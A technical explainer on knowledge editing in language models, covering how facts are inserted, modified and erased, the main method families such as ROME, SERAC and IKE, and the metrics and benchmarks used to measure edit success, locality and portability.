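# Inserting, modifying and erasing facts in language models

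## Facts in a language model and what an edit is

Knowledge editing changes what a trained language model outputs about particular facts without retraining it from scratch. An edit may add a fact the model lacks, replace one it holds, or remove one. Models learn facts from very large collections of text, and some of those facts later become outdated, as when a footballer changes clubs or a country changes presidents. Others were wrong or private from the start. Retraining the model for each correction would cost far too much. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the goal as efficiently altering a model's behaviour in one domain without harming its performance on other inputs.

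### What it means for a model to hold a fact

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. To produce a sentence, software picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the function again. The model's weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training, determine these probabilities. They contain no list of facts that an engineer could open and correct.

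In a language model, what a person would call knowing a fact appears only as a pattern in the probabilities it assigns to text. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which GPT models reliably complete with "Seattle". *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle" after a nearly identical prompt. Adding random noise to the model's internal representation of "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001, so the answer depended on the subject and not merely on the shape of the sentence.

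One correct completion is weak evidence that a model stores a fact. The model may have memorised a particular sentence, so that a small change of wording breaks the answer. Or it may have linked two names and ignored the relation between them, so that it answers Ulm to any question about Einstein and a place. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020) distinguishes both cases from real storage, which lets many different queries retrieve the fact. It describes a test with 100,000 facts and a set of controls that paired facts with the same subject but different relations, such as Einstein's birth in Ulm and his death in Princeton. The model recalled 98% of the statements as originally worded, and 95% when an ellipsis was added to the query.

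Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote 328 paraphrases covering 38 relations and found that every model they tried answered them with poor consistency. Those models are now very old and small, but the problem persists. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) deals with models that answer a question correctly and then fail on a paraphrase, and it treats this inconsistency as a practical signal because it is hard to determine directly whether a model "knows" something. In practice, then, a model holds a fact to the degree that it reliably gives the right answer across many wordings of the question, and how well it does depends on which wordings the tester thought of.

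### The fact triple and the edit request

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (s, r, o), such as (Messi, plays for, Inter Miami). To test a model on a triple, they turn the subject and relation into a prompt, such as "Lionel Messi plays for", and check whether the model supplies the object. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a single triple corresponds to many prompts and often to several acceptable answers. Triples suit simple facts best. An event with several participants and circumstances needs a set of questions and answers.

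An edit request names one triple and the change wanted in it. When Messi left Paris Saint-Germain in 2023, the request for a model trained earlier was (Messi, plays for, Paris Saint-Germain → Inter Miami). It also carries a second demand, that everything else stay as it was. Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues (2025), in *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs*, write the two demands as one rule. If f is the original model, f′ the edited model and o′ the new object, then

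f′(x) = o′ for every prompt x within the scope of the edit, and f′(x) = f(x) for every other x.

This rule can require wrong answers if the scope covers only rewordings. "Which league does Messi play in?" is not a rewording of the question about his club, so the edited model would have to keep giving the French league, which is now wrong. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* and argue that a proper test must include the other facts that change because of the edit.

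### Four families of methods

**Fine-tuning on the new fact.** Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on a few examples that state the new fact, until the model produces it. Plain fine-tuning changes the original weights without limiting the effect to that fact, so the model may lose other knowledge. Some variants, such as LoRA, freeze the original weights and train small added matrices instead.

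**Direct weight editing** methods calculate a specific change to a small part of the network's original weights and apply it. ROME, from Meng and colleagues, alters one layer to edit one fact, and its successor MEMIT can edit thousands of facts at once. MEND trains a second network to predict the weight change.

SERAC, GRACE and WISE store edits in a separate memory that is consulted at run time, leaving the model's original weights unchanged. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) introduced SERAC, which keeps edits in a cache. A classifier estimates whether a new question falls under one of them, and if so, a second model answers using the stored edit. GRACE keeps a codebook of corrected internal states and substitutes one when a matching input arrives. *Locas* (2026) describes WISE as adding a side memory for edits and a trained router that chooses between it and the original weights.

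Some methods put the new fact in the prompt and leave the model's original weights unchanged. ICE, the baseline of Cohen and colleagues, adds a sentence before the question that begins "Imagine that" and states the new fact. IKE retrieves worked examples that show the model when to use a new fact and when to keep its old answer.

If an edit leaves the weights unchanged, the old fact can still be recovered. When an operator stops putting "Imagine that Messi plays for Inter Miami" before each question, the old answer comes back. Anyone who obtains the weights of a SERAC-edited model without its cache also gets the old answer. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao et al., 2024) counts it as an advantage of weight editing that users with access to the weights cannot bypass the edit in this way. This matters more for someone's home address than for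 a footballer's club.

In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) timed the methods and found that changing the weights adds no delay when the model answers, whereas external memories are quicker to update but slower to use. They describe WISE as leaving the base weights unchanged, but group it with the parameter-modifying methods in their experiments because it stores the new fact in added parameters.

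### Where the weights hold a fact

Direct weight editing grew out of an account of how a transformer, the usual design for language models, recalls facts. In this account, the feed-forward part of the middle layers, which processes each token position separately, works as a key-value store. One weight matrix responds to the subject (the key), and the next returns properties of that subject (the value).

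Researchers still dispute this account. Meng and colleagues supported it by scrambling the subject of a prompt, then restoring single internal states to see which brought back the right answer. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward states had a much larger effect than restoring the states of attention, which moves information between tokens. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes the evidence from probing and editing as strong. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, call the account "at best, an oversimplification", partly because the same techniques locate grammar as readily as facts. For example, the team traced the difference between "this" and "these" to two neurons.

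Hase and colleagues found that, for 652 facts that GPT-J already completed correctly, the choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success. Knowing where the tracing method placed each fact raised that figure by only 0.1 percentage points. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) offers an explanation based on newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Most facts in the study needed several layers, often not adjacent ones, and most had at least one alternative set of layers that also sufficed. An edit may therefore work because it interrupts a necessary step in the computation, wherever the fact is stored. If so, a successful edit at some layer is not good evidence that the layer stored the fact.

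### Edit success, locality and portability

Testers of edits sort their questions into three sets. Set E contains the edited question and its rewordings, set D contains questions whose answers depend on the edited fact, and set U contains unrelated questions. Write f(x) for the answer the original model gives to question x, f′(x) for the edited model's answer, and 1[…] for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then:

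Edit success = average of 1[f′(x) = y] over the questions x in E, where y is the requested answer.

Locality = average of 1[f′(x) = f(x)] over the questions x in U.

Portability = average of 1[f′(x) = y] over the questions x in D, where y is the answer that follows from the edit.

These follow the definitions in Zhang and colleagues and in Ren and colleagues, with one difference of labelling. Many papers, including that of Ren and colleagues, split edit success into reliability (the exact question) and generalization (the rewordings). For Messi's transfer, a very small test might look like this:

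| Question | Answer before the edit | Answer wanted after it | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lionel Messi plays for…? | Paris Saint-Germain | Inter Miami | Edit success |
| Which club is Messi's team? | Paris Saint-Germain | Inter Miami | Edit success |
| Which club does Leo Messi play for? | Paris Saint-Germain | Inter Miami | Portability |
| Which league does Messi play in? | Ligue 1 | Major League Soccer | Portability |
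| In which country does Messi live? | France | United States | Portability |
| Where was Messi born? | Rosario | Rosario | Locality |
| Which club does Kylian Mbappé play for? | Paris Saint-Germain | Paris Saint-Germain | Locality |

Suppose the edited model answers "Inter Miami" to the first three questions, still places Messi in Ligue 1 and in France, correctly answers "Rosario", and now places Mbappé at Inter Miami too. Edit success is 100%, portability 33% and locality 50%, so reporting edit success alone would hide the three errors.

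Two rows of the table involve choices that the formulas don't show. Mbappé left Paris for Madrid in 2024, so the answer that locality rewards is out of date. Locality compares the edited model with the model before the edit, not with current facts. A player usually lives in the country where the club is based, but this doesn't follow logically, so whoever builds the test has to decide whether country of residence belongs in D. Zhang and colleagues also place alternative names such as "Leo Messi" under portability, though a question that uses one could equally be classed as a rewording.

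Niu and colleagues, citing Yao and colleagues, report that editing methods from 2023 scored about 90% on reworded questions but about 50% on portability. They also added stricter tests. In one, a model edited to make Rome the capital of Canada should also answer "Canada" when asked which country has Rome as its capital. The editing method ROME failed this kind of reversal.

Scores also depend on how answers are graded. Hase and colleagues measured how far an edit raised the probability of the new object, as a fraction of the largest possible rise, and ROME reached 99% on GPT-J. Zhang and colleagues object that a higher probability does not guarantee that the model will output the new object, so they counted how often it did. Ren and colleagues let the models write freely and had another language model judge whether the meaning was right. Under those conditions, every method they class as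 parameter-modifying scored well below the near-perfect figures in earlier papers, even after a single edit.

Their locality scores need careful reading, however. An unedited model always agrees with itself, so by the formula it must score 100%. But in their results, the unedited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scores 15.5%. This score apparently reflects how many of the unrelated questions the model answers correctly, so it is more useful to compare an edited model's score with 15.5% than with 100%.

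Portability also depends on the facts a model held before the edit. After an edit that moves Messi to Inter Miami, the model can give his new league only if it already held the fact that Inter Miami plays in Major League Soccer. Cohen and colleagues therefore kept only test questions whose underlying facts the model got right beforehand. This left 29% of the questions for the small GPT-2 and recently added facts, and 94% for GPT-3 and facts about popular subjects.

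## The three operations and how to tell them apart

Zhang and colleagues define the three operations by what a model holds before and after the edit. They write θ for the original model, θ′ for the edited one, F for the editing procedure, k for a fact and ∅ for the absence of a fact:

Insertion: θ′ = F(θ, ∅ → k)

Modification: θ′ = F(θ, k → k′)

Erasure: θ′ = F(θ, k → ∅)

Insertion adds a fact that was not in the model, such as the launch date of a product released after training ended. Modification changes the object the model gives for a subject and relation, for example by updating Messi's club after a transfer. Erasure removes a fact, such as a private address, without supplying a true replacement. If the new object is written as ∅, the edit does not specify what the model should output after the erasure, even though a language model always outputs some text.

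Zhang and colleagues divide modification into amendment and disruption. An amendment replaces a wrong or outdated object with the correct one. A disruption replaces a correct object with a wrong one, such as changing the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome. Researchers use disruptions to test methods because a model is unlikely to give the false answer before the edit. Zhang and colleagues consider disruption harder than amendment for the same reason.

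### One request, several operations

In this notation, ∅ means that the model holds no object for the subject and relation, whether or not one exists in the world. Cohen and colleagues make this explicit by defining an edit as a modification if the model already encodes an object for the subject and relation, and as an injection (their word for insertion) if it does not. The operation therefore depends on both the edit request and the prior state, meaning what the model held about the subject and relation before the edit.

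Whether a request is an insertion or a modification depends on what the model already holds. The request (Messi, plays for, Inter Miami) is a modification for a model trained on text up to 2022, which answers "Paris Saint-Germain". A very small model may name a different club each time, and for that model the same request is an insertion. A model trained in 2024 probably answers "Inter Miami" already. Zhang and colleagues require an edit to change the model's output on the requested fact, so by their definition this last case is not an edit. Erasure also depends on what the model held before. If it never held someone's address, a test that finds no address afterwards doesn't show that the method works.

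In practice, researchers often classify an edit by the dataset it comes from. Regardless of the model being tested, KnowEdit, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests insertion with 1,266 facts from a set added to Wikidata, a public database of triples, after July 2022, and tests modification with other datasets. But a recent fact may replace one the model already stores. If a player changed clubs in August 2022, a model trained earlier may well have stored the player's previous club, and the "insertion" is then a modification.

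Some researchers do not separate insertion from modification, while others leave insertion out of editing. *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes editing as modifying or deleting knowledge, and discusses the injection of structured facts under knowledge acquisition. *MindBridge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents an insertion as (s, r, ∅) → (s, r, o*), where o* is the new object, and includes it in the definition of replacement. This makes sense for MindBridge because its training raises the probability of o* without referring to the old object, so the calculation is the same in both cases. The difference matters more in testing, because after a modification the tester has to check whether the old answer still appears under some wordings, while after an insertion there is no old answer.

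### Measuring the prior state

Researchers find out what a model knows before an edit by asking it questions. The simplest test is a single question. *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2021) defines a model as knowing a fact if it correctly fills the gap in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___".

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, replaced the single test with a graded one called SliCK. They put each question to PaLM 2-S, a Google model, under ten prompts. Each prompt began with four randomly chosen example questions and answers about the same relation. For each prompt they recorded one greedy answer, which the model builds by taking the most probable token at every step, and 16 sampled answers, which involve some randomness. That makes 170 answers per question. They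 then calculated the share of correct answers, P, separately for greedy and sampled answers:

| Grade | Condition | Share of questions | Example (true answer) | Some of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy P = 1 | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy P between 0 and 1 | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Belmopan, Punta Gorda |
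| WeaklyKnown | Greedy P = 0, sampled P above 0 | 17% | What is Scott McGrew's occupation? (Journalist) | Film director, Actor, Musician, Journalist |
| Unknown | P = 0 for both | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas |

The grades predict the model's accuracy after fine-tuning well. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on HighlyKnown questions only, then tested it on different questions of all four grades. When they stopped training at the best point, it correctly answered 98.7% of the HighlyKnown questions, 60.1% of the MaybeKnown, 9.0% of the WeaklyKnown and 0.6% of the Unknown.

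SliCK still has two gaps when used to classify an edit. Its ten prompts vary the examples placed before the question but not the question itself, so a fact could get the top grade and still fail on a paraphrase. The usual test, which Cohen and colleagues describe as a range of queries that express the same subject and relation, covers this better. SliCK also compares the model's output with only one correct answer, so the grade shows that "Hubbard County" never appeared but not whether the wrong answers varied or were always the same.

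The line between new and known facts depends on the purpose of the study. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, applied SliCK to Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models and kept only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts. This gives a clear contrast but discards the middle grades, which made up 40% of the questions for PaLM 2-S. *Train-Attention* (2024) counts a fact as new only if the model's accuracy on it before the update is zero, and recommends drawing a fresh sample of facts for models outside the LLaMA family. *MQuAKE* (2023), a benchmark of questions that require several facts in sequence, does the opposite and drops facts that GPT-J cannot recall, so that its edits have something to change.

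All of these tests rely on the model's answers. Cao and colleagues list studies that found such questioning inconsistent, inaccurate or unreliable. The main alternative is to train a small classifier to detect the fact in the model's internal states. Cao and colleagues note, however, that the classifier's success may reflect what it learned in training rather than what the model stored.

### Hard cases

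**A subject new to the model.** Inserting a fact about an unfamiliar subject can affect other facts, even though there is no earlier object to replace. The unfamiliar name is still a string of familiar tokens, and the model will produce an answer about it. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on facts about invented places. When it learned that a place called "Bergadena" was in Greece, it began to give wrong answers about real cities such as Milan. Facts about a place labelled "Loc_fcfb42" had no such effect. The name-like string apparently shared internal representations with real cities. So ∅ means that the model has no stable answer about the subject, not that the relevant part of the network is empty.

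A model may give a wrong answer with high probability even though it stores nothing about the subject, such as answering "English" for the original language of almost any novel. Repeating the question will not expose this, because the guess is stable. A tester also has to vary the subject, for instance by asking about an invented novel or by scrambling the model's representation of the subject, as Meng and colleagues did in their tracing experiments. If the model still answers "English", the answer comes from the relation. The request is then an insertion for this novel, although the new answer still has to outweigh a strong default.

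**A falsehood the model holds.** Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that names Frankfurt as the capital of Germany. If it does so across many wordings, and does not give the same answer for other countries, it holds an object for this subject and relation. Replacing Frankfurt with Berlin is then a modification, or an amendment in the terms of Zhang and colleagues. The edit does supply a true fact that the model lacks, but that doesn't make it an insertion, because the new fact is missing before every successful modification, including Messi's transfer. The two operations differ in whether the model already holds another object for the subject and relation. SliCK would grade Berlin as Unknown here, as it does Hubbard County, so a tester also needs to record the model's most frequent wrong answer.

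**The right answer in one wording only.** Here the model already gives the requested object some of the time, and the edit would make that answer more reliable. The rules above classify this case differently. Gekhman and colleagues count any correct answer among the 170 as some degree of knowledge, so for them the fact is not new. Under the single test of Jang and colleagues, the result depends on the test sentence. Neither "insertion" nor "modification" describes the edit well, and it's more informative to report the share of correct answers before and after.

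The threshold should also depend on the stakes. If a footballer's club has been updated, an old answer that surfaces once in 170 attempts hardly matters, but if someone wants their home address removed, one correct answer in 170 may be enough to show that the model holds it.

**Relations with several true objects.** A person has one date of birth but may have several siblings and occupations. For such relations, Cohen and colleagues define an insertion as an enlargement of a set:

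(s, r, {o₁, …, oₙ}) → (s, r, {o₁, …, oₙ, o*})

Their example edit gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The prior state is the whole list of siblings the model holds, and the edit should leave his sister Tyka Nelson in it. Scoring only the new name would not check this. The list is also hard to measure, because a model asked for a sibling of Prince may name only one even if it holds others.

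The definition of a relation can change which operation an edit requires. If "plays for" means a player's club, a transfer is a modification. Under Wikidata's broader "member of sports team", Cristiano Ronaldo has both a national team and a club, so a transfer replaces one value in the set and keeps the other.

### Facts sorted by date

Before researchers tested the prior state of individual models, they sorted facts by comparing two dates. Jang and colleagues used two collections of text. The first, D0, was the material on which T5, a Google model, had trained: web pages from April 2019 and Wikipedia from May 2020. The second, D1, was a smaller set of recent news. They put facts into three classes:

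- *Invariant* facts appear in D0 and cannot conflict with D1, such as Barack Obama's birthplace.
- *Updated* facts have different answers in the two collections, such as the current US president.
- *New* facts appear in D1 and not in D0.

Eleven hired experts verified the items and searched the training text, so the claim that an answer was absent from D0 isn't based only on a guess about dates. A sentence with a fixed date, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo played for ___ in 2010", also counts as invariant, so adding a date turns a fact that needs replacing into one that stays true.

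However, a model may not retain a fact that appears in its training text. Before any further training, T5 answered only 24% of the invariant items correctly. It may have missed some of the others because of their wording, but many were probably facts it had never retained. Similarly, T5 may never have held the old answer to an "updated" item, and learning the new answer is a replacement only if it did.

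To compare training methods, Jang and colleagues divided what a model forgot by what it gained:

FUAR = loss on invariant items ÷ (gain on updated items + gain on new items)

With plain continued training, accuracy on invariant items fell from 24.2% to 12.9%, and FUAR was 1.08, so the model lost slightly more than it gained. The best method, which froze T5's original encoder (the part that reads the input) and trained a second, smaller one beside it, scored 0.28. FUAR adds together the gains on updated and new items, but every method was at least twice as accurate on updated items as on new ones. Plain training, for example, reached 10.2% on updated items and 3.8% on new ones. This suggests that updating was easier than inserting, but the two sets contain different questions, so the gap may be partly due to their difficulty.

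Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2024), in *WikiFactDiff*, compared Wikidata snapshots from 4 January 2021 and 27 February 2023. They labelled each triple as new, obsolete or static, then grouped the triples that share a subject and relation, because changes within such a group belong together. For example, they point out that it makes no sense to remove the old figure for Japan's population without supplying the new one. The combination of labels in a group determines the type of update. The last column below shows the operation for a model that holds exactly the facts in the older snapshot.

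| Type of update | What happened between the snapshots | Count | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReplaceObject | One object gave way to another | 32,875 | Modification |
| Archive | Every object stopped being true | 2,798 | Erasure |
| AddObject | A new object joined others that remain true | 1,533 | Insertion |
| AddRelation | An existing subject gained a relation, such as a date of death | 155,105 | Insertion |
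| AddEntity | The subject itself is new, such as ChatGPT | 132,857 | Insertion |
| Other | Rarer and mixed cases | 2,520 | Varies |

Additions make up 88% of the updates and replacements 10%, but Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested editing methods only on replacements, because the other types would have needed new algorithms. The archive type is the closest to erasure, but the match is loose. For example, when a coach leaves a club, an updated model could keep the fact that the coach once worked there.

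Dates in a database are also an imperfect guide to what changed in the world. *TemporalWiki* (2022), which built training and test sets from successive versions of Wikipedia and Wikidata, warns that not every update there reflects a change in world knowledge. *MQuAKE* found that most differences between its two Wikidata versions were changes to the database's categories, such as reclassifying the *Encyclopédie* from "encyclopedia" to "written work". Its compilers therefore hand-picked six relations in which changes were likely to be real. Ammar Khodja and colleagues acknowledge that an added relation, such as the population of a little-known village, may simply have been missing from the older snapshot. They require new subjects to have a recorded creation date after the first snapshot.

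Comparing snapshots from two dates can miss what a model stored before an edit. Ronaldo's club changes from Juventus to Al-Nassr between the two snapshots, but Jang and colleagues use his 2021 move from Juventus to Manchester United as an example of an update. A model trained on text up to early 2022 may therefore store Manchester United, which is correct at neither date, and such facts fall outside the three labels. The request for Al-Nassr would still be a modification, but a tester who checked only whether "Juventus" had disappeared would be looking for the wrong old answer.

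### How many benchmark edits replace anything

Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset contains 21,919 edits that each change a true fact to a false one. Ammar Khodja and colleagues count every edit as a replacement, but for a given model, most may not be. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) tested whether two models gave the old answer before the edit. It sampled 100 edits from CounterFact and 100 from zSRE, a question-answering dataset, and ran the zSRE questions in both directions, from true to false and from false to true.

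| Edits | Model | Model held the old answer | Model already gave the requested answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | GPT-J | 8% | 0% |
| CounterFact | Llama-2-7b-chat | 18% | 2% |
| zSRE, true to false | GPT-J | 38% | 5% |
| zSRE, true to false | Llama-2-7b-chat | 58% | 24% |
| zSRE, false to true | GPT-J | 35% | 38% |
| zSRE, false to true | Llama-2-7b-chat | 37% | 58% |

By this measure, about nine in ten CounterFact edits were insertions for GPT-J, and about eight in ten for Llama-2-7b-chat. The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because a test based on short completions misses facts the model gives only in response to other prompts. In the false-to-true direction, Llama-2-7b-chat already gave the requested answer to 58% of the zSRE questions, so a method could leave those facts unchanged and still appear to succeed.

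Rosati and colleagues then asked the edited models to write articles about the subject of each edit and about a related subject, and scored the articles with a trained rating model. *Edit consistency* measures whether an article fits the edit, and *factual consistency* measures whether it still gets other facts right. Replacing a true answer with a false one scored slightly lower on edit consistency than inserting a fact, while correcting a false answer generally scored higher. This agrees with the view of Zhang and colleagues that disruption is harder than amendment. Whether modification is harder than insertion therefore depends on whether the edit replaces a true answer or corrects a false one.

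Factual consistency showed the reverse pattern. It was better when an edit overwrote a true answer than when it inserted a fact, and mostly worse when an edit corrected a false answer. Rosati and colleagues suggest that a model that lacks one fact about a subject may also lack related facts. If so, low scores after an insertion partly reflect gaps that existed before the edit rather than damage the edit caused. These results are less reliable than those for edit consistency. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the rating model and human raters was 0.78 for edit consistency but 0.45 for factual consistency. Agreement among the human raters was only 0.55 and 0.21, respectively.

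The differences in the articles were too small to change how the editing methods compared. They were much larger in ordinary tests, which check only the next few words after a prompt. Fine-tuning scored up to 40% higher on edit success when the model already gave the requested answer, or when the edit corrected a false one, than when the edit inserted a new fact. With Llama-2-7b-chat, IKE and MEND could also score much higher on replacements than on insertions. Rosati and colleagues recommend controlling for the type of edit in these short tests.

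## Adding a fact the model lacks

Insertion looks like the easiest of the three operations because the model has no old object to replace. For example, an editor might add the fact (ChatGPT, developer, OpenAI) to a model trained before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. After a successful insertion, the model answers "OpenAI" however a user words the question. It also connects the new fact to facts it already holds, so it can name the city where ChatGPT's developer has its headquarters. If a relation allows several objects, the model keeps the other true ones, so a model that learns to list ChatGPT among OpenAI's products should still list GPT-3.

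A model that lacks a fact may still guess at it. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. As soon as the models learned facts about the people in the training data, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people outside it. An inserted fact therefore has to become more probable than the model's existing guess.

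### Writing to an unfamiliar subject

In the key-value account of recall, the feed-forward layers look up a fact by its subject. In the version Zucchet and colleagues summarise, an early attention layer first makes the key by combining a name's tokens into one internal representation at the last one. After the lookup, a later attention layer selects the attribute the text requires.

ROME intervenes in the feed-forward step. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) describes it as adding a new key-value pair to a feed-forward layer. In simplified form, the calculation is:

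W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ ÷ (k·k)

Here W is the layer's original weight matrix, k is the subject's key, and v is the value that leads the model to output the new object. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For another subject, with key h, the layer's output becomes:

W′h = Wh + (v − Wk) × (k·h) ÷ (k·k)

If the two keys overlap, so that k·h is large, the edit also shifts answers about the other subject toward the new fact. The full method reduces this effect by accounting for the keys the layer usually receives, but it still relies on k to identify the subject.

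A famous name appears in many contexts in a model's training data, so the model probably forms nearly the same key for it each time. For an unfamiliar name, the model has to build the key from the name's tokens. That key may shift with the surrounding words, which would make the edit fail under some wordings. It may also resemble the keys of real names, in which case the edit would change answers about them.

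*Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?* (2023) compares texts that models wrote after ROME edits. ROME gave reasonable results when only the subject was unfamiliar, as in the ChatGPT example, but failed when the object was unfamiliar too. The paper's explanation is that ROME then has neither a well-formed key nor a well-formed value. The evidence is weak because it comes from only a few sample texts.

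There is clearer evidence that ROME depends on the subject's representation. *Everything is Editable* (2024) reports that its accuracy on edited questions was 77.9% when it wrote at the subject's last token and 44.1% when it wrote at the question's last token. On reworded questions, the same change lowered accuracy from 68.4% to 23.6%. This is a practical problem for news, since a paragraph about an event often has no single subject to write to.

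Kaplan and colleagues, whose invented name "Bergadena" disturbed answers about Milan, also measured how this effect grows with the overlap between names, using fine-tuning instead of ROME. They recombined pieces of real names, then made the results less natural by swapping some pieces for random characters. Before training, they measured how similar the model's representations of these names were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. They then trained the model on 10,000 invented facts for each kind of name and measured how much its accuracy on real facts fell.

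| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on real facts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Recombined from real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |

With a million facts, the loss reached 39 points for the recombined names and stayed at 4 or below for the identifiers. The recombined names are the more realistic case, because new people, places and companies usually have ordinary-sounding names.

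### Why varied statements work better than repetition

A model can learn to recite a sentence without being able to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with biographies of 100,000 invented people, each giving details such as a birth date, a birthplace and a university. They trained models on all the biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half. When each person had only one biography, with its sentences in a fixed order, accuracy was close to zero, even with larger models and longer training. Accuracy improved greatly when each person had several biographies with different wordings or sentence orders.

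The models' internal states suggest why. A model trained on varied biographies of each person stored the person's details almost entirely in its representation of the name, while a model trained on a single biography per person spread them across the other words of the text. If the sentence about Princeton always follows the same birth date, the model can predict "Princeton" partly from the date. When the wording and order vary, the only reliable cue is the name, which a later question will also contain.

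O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, found a similar effect when they fine-tuned a newer model, Qwen3-4B, on invented facts, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. They trained the model on either one statement in two formats or 24 varied examples, which included rewordings, questions and consequences. A lenient grade required only that the model's answer contain the relevant fact, while a strict grade required the right conclusion, such as that a Zorvathine container would melt if it held liquid nitrogen.

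After training on the repeated statement, the model scored 26 to 28 points lower on the strict grade than on the lenient one. With varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Training on the repeated statement for eight times as many steps did not consistently improve performance on questions that required using the fact. Varied rewordings without any worked consequences cut the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4, so the benefit doesn't depend on showing the model the conclusions in advance.

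Some of the benefit of varied phrasing comes from teaching the model how to retrieve facts in general. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a small model on the capitals of invented countries. One copy saw each fact only as a statement, and the other saw it in five forms, including a question and a command. Both copies then received identical training on 1,000 new capitals, written only as statements. They completed the trained statements about equally well (99.5% and 99.7% accuracy). When the prompt was a list item such as "- Capital of X:", a form neither copy had seen, accuracy was 0% for the first copy and 97.7% for the second.

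The earlier training helped even when its facts were false or were about currencies instead of capitals, so the model carried over the ability to respond to a form of request. But on possessive prompts such as "X's capital is", accuracy rose only from 3.9% to 16.5%. When Jang, Kim and Lee replaced the first copy's internal state just before the answer with the state that the trained statement produced, accuracy on the list form rose from 0% to 96.3%. The copy had therefore learned the capitals but could not retrieve them from that prompt. A model that fails a paraphrase test after an insertion may likewise have learned the fact but be unable to retrieve it from the paraphrase.

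Connecting a new fact to existing knowledge is a separate problem. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, gave each continent an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe. They trained models to label some places correctly without explaining the rule, then tested them on other places. Across eleven models and 70 relations, success depended strongly on how easily a linear classifier could read the underlying relation, here the continent, from the model's internal states before training, and less on whether the model could recall it when asked. This suggests that two facts a model recalls equally well may differ in how well they support new ones.

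### Keeping the other true answers

When a relation has several true objects, a model can learn the new one and lose the others. Ordinary locality tests miss this, because they ask about unrelated subjects. Ma, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models*, introduced a measure called additivity to detect it. It has two scores, both from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The forgetting score measures damage to the original correct answers, and the noise score measures how far wrong answers gain on them:

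Forgetting = 1 − (1 − F) × min(1, C)

Noise = 1 − (1 − N) × min(1, 1 ÷ W)

F is the weighted share of the original correct answers that, after the edit, are less probable than the most probable wrong answer. C is the average probability of the correct answers after the edit, divided by their average before it. N is the weighted share of wrong answers that are now more probable than the least probable original correct answer, and W is the same ratio as C for the wrong answers. The weights slightly favour more probable answers.

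Consider again the edit that gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Suppose the prompt is "A sibling of Prince is" and the model gives these probabilities, invented for illustration:

| Name | Status | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyka Nelson | Sister | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Omarr Baker | Half-brother | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Morris Day | Not a sibling | 0.02 | 0.03 |
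| Sheila E. | Not a sibling | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Nicholas Carminowe | Added by the edit | 0.00 | 0.80 |

One of the two original siblings, Baker, is now less probable than Morris Day, so F is about 0.5. The average probability of the original siblings has fallen to a fifth of its earlier value, so C is 0.2, and the forgetting score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. One of the two wrong names is now more probable than Baker, so N is also about 0.5. The average probability of the wrong names has risen by a third, so the noise score is about 0.63.

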